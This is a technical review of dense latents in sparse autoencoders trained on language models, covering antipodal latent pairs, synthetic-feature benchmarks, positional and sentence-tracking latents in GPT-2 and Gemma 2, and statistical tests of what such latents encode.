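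The table also shows that whether a latent is dense depends partly on the size of the threshold relative to the signal's standard deviation. The same normal signal produces two dense latents if the threshold is below 1.28 standard deviations, and two latents that fire less than 10% of the time if it is higher. Increasing $\lambda$ can therefore remove every dense latent from a dictionary without any change in the language model. This may be one reason the sparsest SAEs for Gemma 2 9B have almost no latents above 10%, so the absence of dense latents there is not evidence against a dense signal.

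*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) solves for the optimal SAE of a single variable, allowing for the possibility that a third latent could help, for example by handling a small cluster of very large values. It finds that one latent is best if the variable is sparse, meaning that it is zero more than half of the time, and that two latents with opposite decoder vectors are best if it is dense. In its experiments, sparse variables did get just one active latent.

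The cut-off at one half is easiest to understand for an L1 penalty. Suppose the decoder bias supplies a constant $b$, one latent encodes how far the variable $x$ lies above $b$, and a second encodes how far it lies below. The penalty is then proportional to $\mathbb{E}|x-b|$, which is smallest when $b$ is the median of $x$. If a non-negative variable is zero more than half of the time, its median is zero, so $x$ never falls below $b$ and the second latent is never active. Otherwise the median is positive, and both latents are used.

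Neither latent should therefore be active on more than half of all tokens, which *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* compares with the 10% to 50% range in Sun and colleagues. The match is suggestive but not exact, since Sun and colleagues also cite earlier reports of latents active on more than 50% of tokens. An L0 penalty also does not inherently favour the median. For example, if a variable is exactly zero on 30% of tokens and large and widely spread on the rest, a single latent that fires on 70% of tokens can minimise the L0 penalty.

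The same paper notes that pairs become unnecessary if latents can be negative, as in the AbsoluteTopK variant. One way to check this is to train such an SAE on the same activations. It should replace each pair with one latent that fires about as often as the two combined.

### Antipodal pairs in trained dictionaries

Sun and colleagues looked for these pairs with an antipodality score. For latent $i$, with encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ and decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, it is

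$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\ \cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j).$$

If another latent's encoder and decoder directions are each nearly opposite to this latent's, both cosines are close to −1 and their product is close to 1. A score above 0.9 requires both cosines to be above 0.9 in absolute value, whereas unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have cosines near zero.

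Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, since both cosines would be positive. To check for this, Sun and colleagues found, for each latent, the other latent whose cosine similarity to it was largest in absolute value, treating the encoder and decoder separately. Scores approached 1 only where both similarities were close to −1, so the high scores come from pairs of latents that point in nearly opposite directions.

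In the Gemma Scope dictionary they examined first, the score rises strongly with firing frequency. Most dense latents have high scores, and those that fire on more than 30% of tokens mostly score above 0.9. The trend also appears in TopK SAEs on layer 11 of GPT-2 and layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and in a JumpReLU SAE on layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, so it can't be specific to Gemma or to the JumpReLU threshold. Independent confirmation is harder to find. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025) also describes nearly antipodal pairs that together reconstruct particular directions of the residual stream, but all three researchers also co-wrote Sun and colleagues' paper.

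The derivation predicts the increase with frequency. A rare, one-sided property such as Arabic script needs one latent, while a signed signal needs two, each of which is dense if the signal is strong compared with the threshold. The less frequent dense latents should be a more mixed group. For example, the alphabet latents in the last layer, which raise or lower the scores of tokens with a given first letter, have a wide range of antipodality scores.

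### Does the second latent cancel errors?

Gao and colleagues conjecture a failure of optimisation in which the rarer latent cancels spurious activations of the denser one. If they are right, both latents should be active on the tokens where this happens, because the decoder adds up the contributions of only the active latents.

By contrast, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop abstract, reports that most high-frequency latents have a partner pointing in the opposite direction, and that the two never fire together. Two independent latents that each fire on 30% of tokens would fire together on 9% of them. The complete lack of overlap is expected if the latents encode the two signs of one quantity, and it rules out cancellation in these pairs.

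The encoder vectors also help distinguish the two explanations. A latent that cancels its partner's mistakes has to detect the tokens on which that partner fires wrongly, so the two encoders should respond to some of the same inputs. If the encoders are exactly opposite, an input that pushes one latent up pushes the other down, so both can be active only in a band near the middle, where activations are weak, and only if the thresholds are low enough. Gao and colleagues reported only the similarity of decoder vectors, which is compatible with either explanation. Sun and colleagues' score also includes the encoder, and it is high for dense latents in GPT-2 with a TopK SAE, the kind OpenAI used, though at layer 11 rather than layer 8.

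OpenAI's remaining argument is that the rarer latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. But values of one sign may be only interference, which is how Gao and colleagues themselves explain the first-token latent's small values at later tokens. Interference can be negative as well as positive, so the first-token direction would have one large positive value per context and many small values on both sides of zero. An SAE with a low enough threshold would represent the small positive values with the first-token latent and the small negative values with its opposite, and nobody could find a meaning for the opposite latent.

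Vafaii and colleagues give a reason to expect some of this interference in any standard SAE. They prove that if two features' directions overlap without being parallel, no function of a single projection can recover the exact probability that one of them is present. An encoder that uses a single direction per latent will therefore make errors on some inputs, however long it trains. On this account, the pair is a sensible way to reduce the error along a line where most of the variation is noise, rather than a failure of the optimiser or evidence that both signs are meaningful.

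An antipodal pair can also arise from two separate features, which may be unrelated. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, moderately sparse features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and a dictionary that recovered them correctly would contain an antipodal pair. The distribution of values along the line would help distinguish the two cases. Two separate features produce a sharp peak at zero from the tokens where neither is present, while the values of a continuous quantity such as position are spread smoothly through the middle of the range.

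Antipodal pairs are therefore good evidence that the SAE is encoding both positive and negative values along one direction, but weak evidence of what causes that variation. A sum of hundreds of rare features with small components along one direction would be close to normally distributed, and an antipodal pair would again be the best way to encode it.

The line may also be one that the language model doesn't use. Suppose the model carries two independent normal signals along perpendicular directions, with variances of 4 and 1, and $\lambda$ is 1. Two pairs aligned with the signals give an average loss of 1.26. Rotating both pairs by 45° raises the loss to 1.35, about 8% more, and if the two variances were equal, the rotation would not change the loss. Sun and colleagues suspect this kind of mixing in latents that seem to follow both sentence and paragraph position. For normal signals, the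 objective favours the directions of greatest and least variance, whether or not later layers read from them.

### Dictionaries trained on known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but researchers can generate artificial activations from features they choose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) did this in *Sparse but Wrong* to study what happens when an SAE has the wrong L0. Each activation is a sum of feature directions, which are all perpendicular to each other. Each feature is either absent or present with a positive size that varies somewhat, and the experimenters control which features tend to occur together.

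The smallest example has five features in 20 dimensions, each present 40% of the time, so two are present on average. The first feature is positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions perfectly. An SAE with an L0 of 1.8 did not, even though it started from the correct solution. Its latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, that component was negative.

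The larger example has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with frequencies falling in equal steps from 34.5% to 5%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11, although the stated frequencies add up to about 10. At an L0 of 11, the SAE again learned the true features. At 5, it mixed correlated features in every latent, most severely in the latents for frequent features. At 18, it also mixed features, but many latents remained correct.

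By the usual 10% threshold, all five features in the small example are dense, as are about 41 of the 50 in the larger one. These experiments therefore show that an ordinary SAE can recover dense features individually, with the right directions, even when the features are correlated. The results also agree with the one-latent rule, because every feature is absent more than half the time and never negative. However, the conditions are favourable, because there are more dimensions than features, so there is no superposition, and the SAE has exactly one latent for each feature.

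When L0 is too low, minimizing reconstruction error favors latents that mix correlated features over latents that match the true ones. With an L0 of 5 in the larger example, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is about 200 to 250, but most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100. If they are right, some dense latents in those SAEs may point in directions that combine a dense feature with its correlates. A low L0 is less likely to create the dense latents themselves, since sparser dictionaries have fewer of them.

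A high L0 is a more plausible cause. At an L0 of 750 on the same layer, some of the SAEs' latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others, which would make those with too high an L0 fire more than they should. These were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of tokens and end up with one threshold for all latents. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a threshold for each latent, did better.

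In the JumpReLU runs on synthetic data, L0 stayed near the true value over a wide range of sparsity coefficients. That makes sense for features that are either clearly present or absent, because moving a threshold within the gap between the two cases doesn't change when the latent fires. A normally distributed signal has no such gap, so its latents fire less often as the coefficient rises, as in the table above. Following one direction through SAEs trained with different coefficients could therefore show whether a dense latent responds to an on-or-off property or a continuous quantity.

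*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a much larger and less idealized test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so superposition is unavoidable. Some features are correlated, and some can occur only when a parent feature does. Firing probabilities range from 0.05% to 40%, and about 34 features are present at once. The recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents, which is too few to represent all the features, and the same is probably true of SAEs for language models.

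No design recovered the true features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs, which train each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself, matched them best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error, reconstructed well by exploiting noise from superposition without learning the true features. A dense latent can likewise improve reconstruction without corresponding to a true feature.

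Neither study shows whether dense latents appear when every true feature is sparse, because both include features above the 10% threshold. SynthSAEBench has only about 15 such features, judging by the published frequency curve. Its main scores are averages over thousands of latents, which could hide both what happens to those 15 features and any spurious dense latents.

The benchmark's settings do allow an estimate of what interference alone could do. About 34 active features, with sizes of 4 to 5 and random directions in 768 dimensions, project onto an unrelated direction with a standard deviation of roughly

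$$\sqrt{34}\times 4.5\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{768}}\approx 0.95 .$$

A latent would need a threshold of about 1.2, a quarter the size of a genuine activation, to fire on 10% of tokens because of this noise. Few latents can have thresholds that low if L0 is 34, because the average latent can then fire on only 0.8% of tokens. Sparse features could still produce dense latents if L0 is too high, or if many features share a component along one direction, which would create much more variation there than random overlap does.

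The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toolkit, which lets users change any part of the synthetic data. Training the same SAEs with the maximum firing probability lowered from 40% to 1% would show whether latents that fire more than 10% of the time still form, and at which values of L0. The unmodified benchmark could also test OpenAI's conjecture about failed optimisation. Its features are never negative and none is present more than 40% of the time, so the one-variable theory predicts no antipodal pairs for individual features. Any such pairs would have to come from interference, from features that happen to point in opposite directions, or from a failure of training.

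## Latents that track token position, sentences and paragraphs

Position is the closest thing to a known feature inside a real language model. Every token has a position in its context, whatever the text is about, so position is a dense signal. Researchers can also check a latent against the true position at every token, much as they can with synthetic data.

### Every possible input at layer 0

GPT-2 small has a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions and adds it to the embedding of the token that stands there. Before the first layer, the residual stream for token $v$ at position $p$ is therefore

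$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{t}_v + \mathbf{p}_p$$

and nothing else. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, used this to generate every activation that an SAE at this site could receive. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the first 128 positions give about 6.4 million combinations. They ran these through one SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on contexts of 128 tokens. The work took a few days, and they call it an informal note.

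Because the two vectors simply add, they expected each latent to respond to the token or to the position, but never to both. To find the positional latents, they averaged each latent's activation over the whole vocabulary at each position, and took the largest of these averages as its score:

$$\text{score}_i = \max_{p}\ \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} f_i(v,p).$$

A latent for the word "the" is active for a handful of the 50,257 tokens, so its average is close to zero everywhere. A latent for positions 40 to 47 is active there for nearly every token and scores high. (So would a latent that was equally active at all positions, which is why the score needs a look at the curves behind it.)

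The scores dropped quickly after about 50 latents, or 0.2% of the dictionary. The activations of these 50 varied little from token to token. For most of them, the average activation formed a bump over a range of neighbouring positions. Each of the first few positions had one or more latents of its own. Chughtai and Lau found that positional latents and token latents were entirely separate at this layer, but did not expect this to hold in later layers, where attention mixes the two kinds of information.

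### A positional latent need not be dense

Positional latents can fire at very different frequencies, as these four examples in a 128-token context show. The last two rows assume that position varies along a straight line and that an antipodal pair of latents encodes it, with thresholds half a standard deviation above and below the mean.

| What the latent responds to | Active at positions | Firing frequency |
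|---|---|---|
| The first token | 0 | 0.8% |
| A band | 40 to 47 | 6% |
| A signal that falls through the context | 0 to 45 | 36% |
| A signal that rises through the context | 82 to 127 | 36% |

A positional latent counts as dense only if its band covers at least 13 of the 128 positions. If all 50 positional latents were dense, at least five would be active on the average token. If neighbouring bands overlap so that two latents are active at each position, the average band covers about five positions and its latent fires on 4% of tokens.

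An SAE can therefore represent a signal that is present at every token using only sparse latents, and a count of dense latents will then miss it. Dense latents can also encode such a signal in the same model, since the two densest latents that Gao and colleagues found at layer 8 rise or fall through the context.

How often a latent fires on a fixed band of positions also depends on the context length. A band of eight positions is 6% of a 128-token context but 0.8% of a 1,024-token one. A latent whose activation rises steadily through the whole context is dense at either length.

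### Why a curved path is cut into bands

A latent can scale its decoder vector but can't change its direction. If the position embeddings lay along a straight line, two latents with opposite decoder vectors could reconstruct them all, and more latents wouldn't help. A latent also couldn't fire only in the middle of the line, because it fires when the projection onto its encoder vector exceeds a threshold, and on a straight line that includes everything beyond some point. The activation peaks in the middle of the context are therefore evidence that the position embeddings follow a curve.

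GPT-2 small's path is curved. Three dimensions hold about 90% of the variance of its position embeddings, and within them the 1,024 positions trace a helix with roughly two turns. To see what an SAE gains by dividing such a path into segments, we can flatten a single turn into a circle of radius $r$.

One option is to use coordinates. Two antipodal pairs, or four latents, reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, with two latents active almost everywhere. The other option is to space $N$ decoder vectors evenly around the circle and let each latent handle its own arc, so that only one is active at a time. With $a = \pi/N$, this loses a share of the squared length equal to

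$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin 2a}{4a} \approx \frac{a^2}{3}.$$

Four bands lose 18%, ten lose 3% and sixteen lose about 1%. The coordinates use two active latents and the bands use only one, so under an L0 penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, ten bands have the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3% of $r^2$. An L1 penalty is also lower for the bands, because the two active coordinates add up to $1.27r$ on average, while a single band latent has a value of about $r$.

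Bands use more latents, so the number of bands should depend on how many latents are available in the dictionary. Chughtai and Lau predicted that the number of positional latents would change predictably with dictionary size, and suggested position embeddings as a simple setting for studying how latents split. The number must eventually stop growing, because 128 latents could give every position in the training context its own direction.

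The shape of the path also helps explain why the first few positions have their own latents. GPT-2 small's earliest position vectors are further apart than later ones, so sharing a latent between two of them would leave a larger reconstruction error. The vectors for neighbouring later positions are almost parallel, so one latent can represent several of them.

Each of these latents can be given an accurate label, such as "positions 40 to 47", but a list of the labels would not show that neighbouring bands have similar decoder vectors, or that the whole set lies along a curve. Chughtai and Lau make the same criticism, and compare these latents to the circular representations of time that Engels and colleagues found in language models. The boundaries between bands may also be arbitrary. A cut at position 37 instead of 40 would reconstruct the embeddings about equally well, so a second SAE could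 have different boundaries for every band and still capture the same signal.

This is close to the third explanation for dense latents, a real subspace with arbitrary axes, except that here the latents are sparse and the arbitrary choice is where one band of positions ends and the next begins. The model does represent position, since its weights include position vectors, but it may not use any single band as a unit.

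### Beyond the training length

GPT-2 small accepts 1,024 tokens, but the SAE was trained on only the first 128 positions. When Chughtai and Lau gave it activations from later positions, its reconstruction error became much worse than that of a random vector of similar length. Positional latents fired as if the token were much earlier in the context. The latents for a given token also became noisier, and unrelated token latents began to fire. For example, a latent for arrows such as "->" was active on the word-piece "leep" late in a context.

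The encoder's arithmetic shows why both kinds fail. Before the activation function, latent $i$ computes

$$\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{t}_v + \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}_p + b_i .$$

For a token latent, training can choose $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $b_i$ so that the middle term does no harm at the 128 positions in the data. Training doesn't ensure this at position 600, where the same term may push the latent over its threshold whatever the token is. The decoder also has no latent for the part of the path beyond the training positions. Chughtai and Lau thought a little more training on longer contexts might fix the SAE.

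The problem extends beyond layer 0. SAEs for GPT-2 small's deeper layers, also trained on 128-token contexts, become less accurate and less sparse at later positions, most severely in layers 1 to 4. This can inflate counts of dense latents, because a latent that fires rarely and correctly within the training length may fire on the wrong tokens in longer contexts and so appear dense.

SAEs for Pythia, a family of models with rotary position encoding, don't seem to have this problem. The obvious explanation is the encoding, which adds no position vector to the residual stream, so a new position introduces no new vector at layer 0. But the Pythia SAEs were also trained on sequences of varying length, which may have helped too.

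### Position neurons

Neurons are part of the language model itself, so any that track position can't be artifacts of an SAE. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neurons across GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. Over 100 million tokens, they correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in four others. They took each neuron's highest correlation in each of the other models, subtracted a baseline computed from randomly rotated neurons, and called the neuron universal if the average difference exceeded 0.5. In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal.

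Gurnee and colleagues describe one family of neurons, called position neurons, that respond to a token's absolute position and largely ignore the token itself. They found these neurons by measuring the mutual information between activation and position, following earlier work by Voita and colleagues on another model family. The neurons were concentrated in layers 0 to 2, and their activations followed various patterns across the context. Gurnee and colleagues were a little surprised that these neurons exist, because the position embeddings could have supplied the same output directly.

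The choice of statistic determines which positional units a search can find. Mutual information measures how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about the activation, so it can detect a ramp, a band or a wave. A rank correlation detects an overall rise or fall and can completely miss a bump in the middle of the context.

Position embeddings also affect SAEs in later layers. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* plotted the average activation of all latents against position, for TopK SAEs on each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. In most layers, the average rose and fell about twice over the 1,024 positions, consistent with the two turns of the helix. In layers 1 to 3, it rose and fell about four times. Zeroing or shuffling the position embeddings removed the pattern, but either change also made the model's predictions worse.

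The doubled rate in the early layers is unexplained. The post speculates that it is connected with position latents, and antipodal pairs could explain the connection. If $\phi$ is the angle around the helix, a pair that encodes $\cos\phi$ has a combined activation of $|\cos\phi|$, which peaks twice per turn. An average over thousands of latents can't confirm this, because a few strongly positional latents could produce the same average as a slight change in many.

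### How a rotary model acquires absolute position

Gemma 2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use rotary position encoding. Inside each attention head, it rotates the query vector of the token at position $m$ and the key vector of the token at position $n$ by angles that depend on their positions. With $\mathbf{R}(m)$ the rotation for position $m$, their match is

$$\langle \mathbf{R}(m)\mathbf{q},\ \mathbf{R}(n)\mathbf{k}\rangle = \mathbf{q}^{\top}\mathbf{R}(n-m)\,\mathbf{k},$$

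which depends on the two positions only through the distance between them. A given token enters the residual stream as the same vector at position 5 and position 500, so an SAE at layer 0 has no position to find. Any positional latent in a later layer has to come from something the model computed.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, traced two sources of this information. The first is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the raw score for a distance $d$ is $f(d)$, the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$ is

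$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}} .$$

The numerator depends only on distance, but the sum in the denominator has $i+1$ terms and therefore depends on absolute position. Suppose a head attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones, and the first token carries a distinctive marker. The head then writes that marker into the residual stream with weight $1/(i+1)$. This weight is 0.2 at position 4 and 0.04 at position 24, but it changes by only 0.001 between positions 500 and 1,000.

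The second source is position-dependent content that earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Position 0 can attend only to itself, so its vector depends only on the first token at every layer. Llama and Mistral begin every context with the same start token, so later tokens can always attend to the same fixed signal there. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced the embedding of Llama's start token, the residual-stream part of the position signal fell by 40% at the earliest positions.

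To measure the signal, Ruscio and colleagues fitted each head's attention with a separate free parameter for every distance, then checked how much more variance the absolute positions explained. In the strongest heads, the gain was 5 percentage points for Llama 3.2 1B, 11 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 24 for Mistral 7B. In Llama, the average gain was about the same on random tokens as on Wikipedia text, so the gain doesn't depend on what the text says. Removing the causal mask cut the gain to between 9% and 35% of its original value, and they attribute the remaining gain to the residual stream. This division is approximate, because removing the mask also changes the model's activations.

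In Mistral, the residual stream's share grew from about half at the first layer to between 85% and 90% by layer 25 of 32. In Llama it stayed between 50% and 70%, and in Qwen it never exceeded 30%. In all three models, most of the effect occurred within the first 25 tokens.

Image models show a similar divide between absolute and rotary position embeddings. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) used SAEs to identify positional features and then tested them with interventions. Models with absolute embeddings store position in the residual stream as coordinate-like features. Models with rotary embeddings reconstruct it through attention, using the image border as a reference. Image models have no causal mask, so the border may serve some of the same functions as the start of the context in a language model.

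### Context, paragraph and sentence latents in Gemma 2 2B

A rotary model can therefore compute absolute position, but an SAE won't necessarily assign dense latents to it. Sun and colleagues checked the dense latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B for this. They ran the model on 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens and, at each token, projected the residual stream onto each latent's decoder vector. They then calculated the Spearman correlation of this projection with three distances: from the last full stop, from the last newline and from the start of the context. Spearman correlation compares the order of two sets of values and ignores their size. They counted a latent as tracking sentences, paragraphs or the context if its correlation with the matching distance was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

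All three kinds appeared, and in the plots they are clear outliers from the other dense latents. Sentence and paragraph trackers are prominent before layer 10, while context trackers appear throughout the model. At layer 5, for example, latent 4341 responds to the beginnings of sentences, 8680 to the beginnings of paragraphs, and 697 to position in the context. Sun and colleagues compare the context trackers to the position neurons in GPT-2 and believe the other two kinds were previously unknown.

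The context trackers are harder to explain from the start-of-context effect than they may seem. Suppose a projection ordered the first 25 of 1,024 positions perfectly and was random after that. Its Spearman correlation with position would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{25}{1024}\right)^3 \approx 0.07 .$$

It would have to order about the first 160 positions to reach 0.4 in this way, so Gemma's context trackers must carry information well past the range in which Ruscio and colleagues found most of their effect. The two results are compatible because Ruscio and colleagues studied attention in three other models, while the Gemma result concerns directions in the residual stream. A small difference between positions 300 and 400 could have little effect on attention and still be enough to order them correctly.

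Sentence trackers can also fire often despite being active in only a narrow band of positions, because the band recurs in every sentence, whereas a band near the start of the context occurs once per context. If sentences average 20 tokens, a latent that is active on the first four tokens of each one fires on 20% of all tokens. So a latent can be dense without rising or falling through the whole context, as long as it tracks position relative to something that recurs.

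### What the correlations leave open

Sun and colleagues had a good reason to use the projection instead of the latent's activation. They suspected that the direction carries positional information even when the value is too small for the latent to fire. But the result therefore describes a direction in the residual stream, and only indirectly the latent. The two latents in an antipodal pair have nearly the same correlation with opposite signs, so one positional direction can count as two positional latents. The projection also includes contributions from any other features that have a component along the decoder vector.

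The test can miss latents that respond to a band of positions. A direction whose projection peaks in the middle of the context could depend entirely on position and still have a correlation near zero. The search also covered only dense latents, so it would have skipped most of the 50 positional latents in GPT-2's layer 0 if their bands are as narrow as they appear. Gemma probably has more positional latents than the number that passed the test.

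A correlation of 0.4 is modest, since distance accounts for only 16% (0.4²) of the variance in rank for a latent at the cutoff. Some of the remaining variance must come from the crude measures of distance, because a full stop can follow an abbreviation or sit inside a decimal, and a sentence can end with a question mark. Other variables could also account for some of it. Words near the start of a sentence differ in grammatical role from those near the end, and latent 4341 is also especially active on topic sentences, which distance from the last full stop cannot explain.

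Sun and colleagues checked one of these measures by inserting formatting newlines that did not begin a new paragraph. Paragraph latent 8680 did not respond to them. This is better evidence than the correlation because it separates newline characters from paragraph breaks, which usually occur together in ordinary text. It suggests that the direction follows real changes of paragraph. However, the published example covers only one latent and comes with no matching check for full stops.

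Sentence and paragraph trackers are the hardest to tell apart because a new paragraph always begins a new sentence. Latents that correlate highly with one distance tend to correlate highly with the other. To count the latents of each kind in each layer, Sun and colleagues had to assign each latent to one class. They ranked sentence tracking second of eight in priority and paragraph tracking sixth, so they counted a latent that passed both tests as a sentence tracker. The relative sizes of the two groups in their counts partly reflect this rule.

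The 0.4 cutoff would have trouble separating sentence latents from paragraph latents even if the two distances were unrelated. Suppose sentence position and paragraph position are independent signals of equal variance along perpendicular directions. A direction at an angle $\theta$ from the sentence axis has a correlation of $\cos\theta$ with the sentence signal and $\sin\theta$ with the paragraph signal. Both exceed 0.4 when $\theta$ is between about 24° and 66°, which is almost half of the quarter-circle. Many latents pointing in random directions within this plane would therefore pass both tests.

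Sun and colleagues suspect this mixing. If the best single latent predicts a distance nearly as well as all the positional projections at a layer combined, the SAE has probably found the model's own axis. If the combination predicts it much better, the plane is real, but the labels on individual latents don't describe the model's own axes.

Controlled text could provide stronger evidence than correlations. An experimenter could place the same sentence first, fifth and twentieth in a paragraph, and place the same paragraph at different points in the context. A latent that tracks only sentences should give the same sequence of values each time, while the values of a mixture would shift with the paragraph. This is probably the closest possible equivalent of the layer-0 experiment on GPT-2 for a rotary model, which has no table of position vectors from which to generate every possible input.

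## Statistical tests of what other dense latents respond to

For dense latents that don't track position, a researcher has to guess which variable matters and then choose a statistic that would reveal it. Sun and colleagues automated this for Gemma 2 2B. Some of their tests compare a latent's activity with labels on the text, and others use only the latent's encoder or decoder vector.

### Words that carry meaning

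Sun and colleagues recorded the activations of dense latents on 10,000 sentences (about 200,000 tokens) from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American prose in which every word has a part-of-speech tag. They merged the tags into about twenty broad categories, such as nouns, articles and conjunctions, and measured how well each category predicts whether a latent fires.

Their measure was the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one token on which the latent fires and one on which it doesn't. The AUC is the probability that the predictor is higher for the first, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Here a token is either in category $C$ or not, and the AUC reduces to

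$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(C \mid \text{fires}) - P(C \mid \text{silent})\big].$$

The broad categories still didn't predict well enough, so Sun and colleagues combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one class of "meaningful words". This class reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers, while articles, prepositions and conjunctions did worse.

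An AUC of 0.8 is better than it sounds. Suppose that half of all tokens are meaningful words, which is roughly right for English prose. A latent with firing frequency $p$ that never fires on anything else has an AUC of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4(1-p)},$$

or 0.78 at a frequency of 10% and 0.81 at 20%. Many of the early-layer latents are only just dense, so a score near 0.8 means that almost all of their activations fall on meaningful words. But such a latent fires on only 20% to 40% of the meaningful words, and the label doesn't explain which ones.

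Because of that gap, the test doesn't rule out the mixture explanation. Rare words are mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives, so a latent that responded to hundreds of unrelated rare words would also fire almost entirely on meaningful words and pass the test. Calculating the share of each common noun's occurrences on which the latent fires could separate the two cases. A mixture of word features should fire nearly always on some nouns and nearly never on others, while a signal about a word's role in the sentence should vary more between occurrences of the same noun.

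The published examples also fit the label imperfectly. In layer 2, latent 15089 fires on words heavy with meaning. Its antipodal partner, 13092, fires on function words such as "the", "in" and "a", but also on proper nouns, which the test counts as meaningful words. The model may have an axis that no part-of-speech category describes. Still, both latents follow a recognisable pattern, unlike the pairs that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, and cancelled errors would be an odd explanation for a latent that picks out function words.

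### First letters of the next token

Sun and colleagues identified alphabet latents from the weights alone, without using their activations. Multiplying a latent's decoder vector by the unembedding matrix gives its direct effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. They took the 100 tokens whose scores rise most and the 100 whose scores fall most. A latent passed if at least 90 tokens in either list began with the same character, ignoring any leading space. This test found 114 latents at layer 25, 21 of them dense.

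Layer 25 is the model's last layer, so no later layer can amplify or cancel what a latent writes there. The weights therefore give the latent's effect on the output almost exactly, apart from the final normalisation. At earlier layers, the same calculation leaves out everything that later layers do with the latent's direction.

The seven dense latents that Sun and colleagues list as examples fire on between 11% of tokens (the latent for U) and 16% (those for T and R). Far fewer than 11% of English words begin with "u", so the U latent must usually fire before words that begin with another letter. It probably makes a graded adjustment to the scores of "u" tokens as a group, on many tokens where the letter is only a possibility or where the model is ruling it out. Comparing the latent's activation with the total probability that the model assigns to tokens beginning with "u" would test this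 directly.

Some sparse latents pass the same test but affect fewer tokens. Latents for "br", "sl" and "cu" each fire on only 0.6% of tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute the range to feature splitting, which may follow how common each letter combination is. So latents with the same kind of function can fall on either side of the 10% threshold, depending on how many tokens they affect.

### The direction of greatest variance

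An SAE could lower its error by using dense latents to represent the top principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Sun and colleagues found that one antipodal pair of dense latents consistently has a cosine similarity above 0.75 with the first principal component. The other dense latents have little of their length in the first five components combined. These results support a much narrower claim than the earlier workshop abstract by Stolfo and colleagues, which reported that dense latents align with principal directions of variance.

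This is evidence against one version of the artifact explanation. If the SAE were doing principal component analysis with its dense latents, as Gao and colleagues suspected of dictionaries with very high $K$, the second and third components should have had pairs too. Most dense latents must respond to something other than raw variance.

The pair on the first component is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues found no obvious meaning for it, and it belongs to none of their other classes. When they compared layer 12 dictionaries of different sizes and L0 values, the aligned latents neither disappeared nor became much more numerous, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of one training run. But any squared-error objective rewards fitting the direction of greatest variance, whether or not the model uses it. A cosine of 0.75 also leaves 44% of the vector's squared length outside the component,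 so the pair could point along a nearby direction that the model uses and that accounts for much of the variance.

Some other dense latents have decoder vectors that line up with the SAE's decoder bias, the constant vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. Sun and colleagues show this for all layers at once but don't make it a class in their taxonomy, and *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* calls the similarity uniquely high for dense latents. A latent parallel to the bias changes the length of that constant part from token to token. This may reflect real variation in the size of a component that every activation contains, or it may be an artifact of the SAE splitting a constant between the bias and a latent that is nearly always on. A histogram of the activations' projections onto the bias would help distinguish the two, since a constant gives a narrow spike and real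 variation gives a broad spread. If the mean and the first principal component point in similar directions, some of these latents may also be ones that the variance test found.

### How the classes change with depth

The mix of classes changes across the model's 26 layers. Meaningful-word latents are most common in the first few layers, where sentence and paragraph trackers are also prominent. Middle layers contain more latents that seem to follow the current topic. Alphabet latents become dense only at the end, alongside latents that respond to directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero.

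Sun and colleagues also compared layers by the principal angles between their dense subspaces, a method that doesn't depend on how anyone labels the latents. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen. They summarised the angles for each pair of layers by their median. With latents above 20% density, the medians showed the blocks at layers 0 to 4 and 10 to 22, and the break in the last few layers. A threshold of 10% gave the same three groups, but the subspaces within each group overlapped less.

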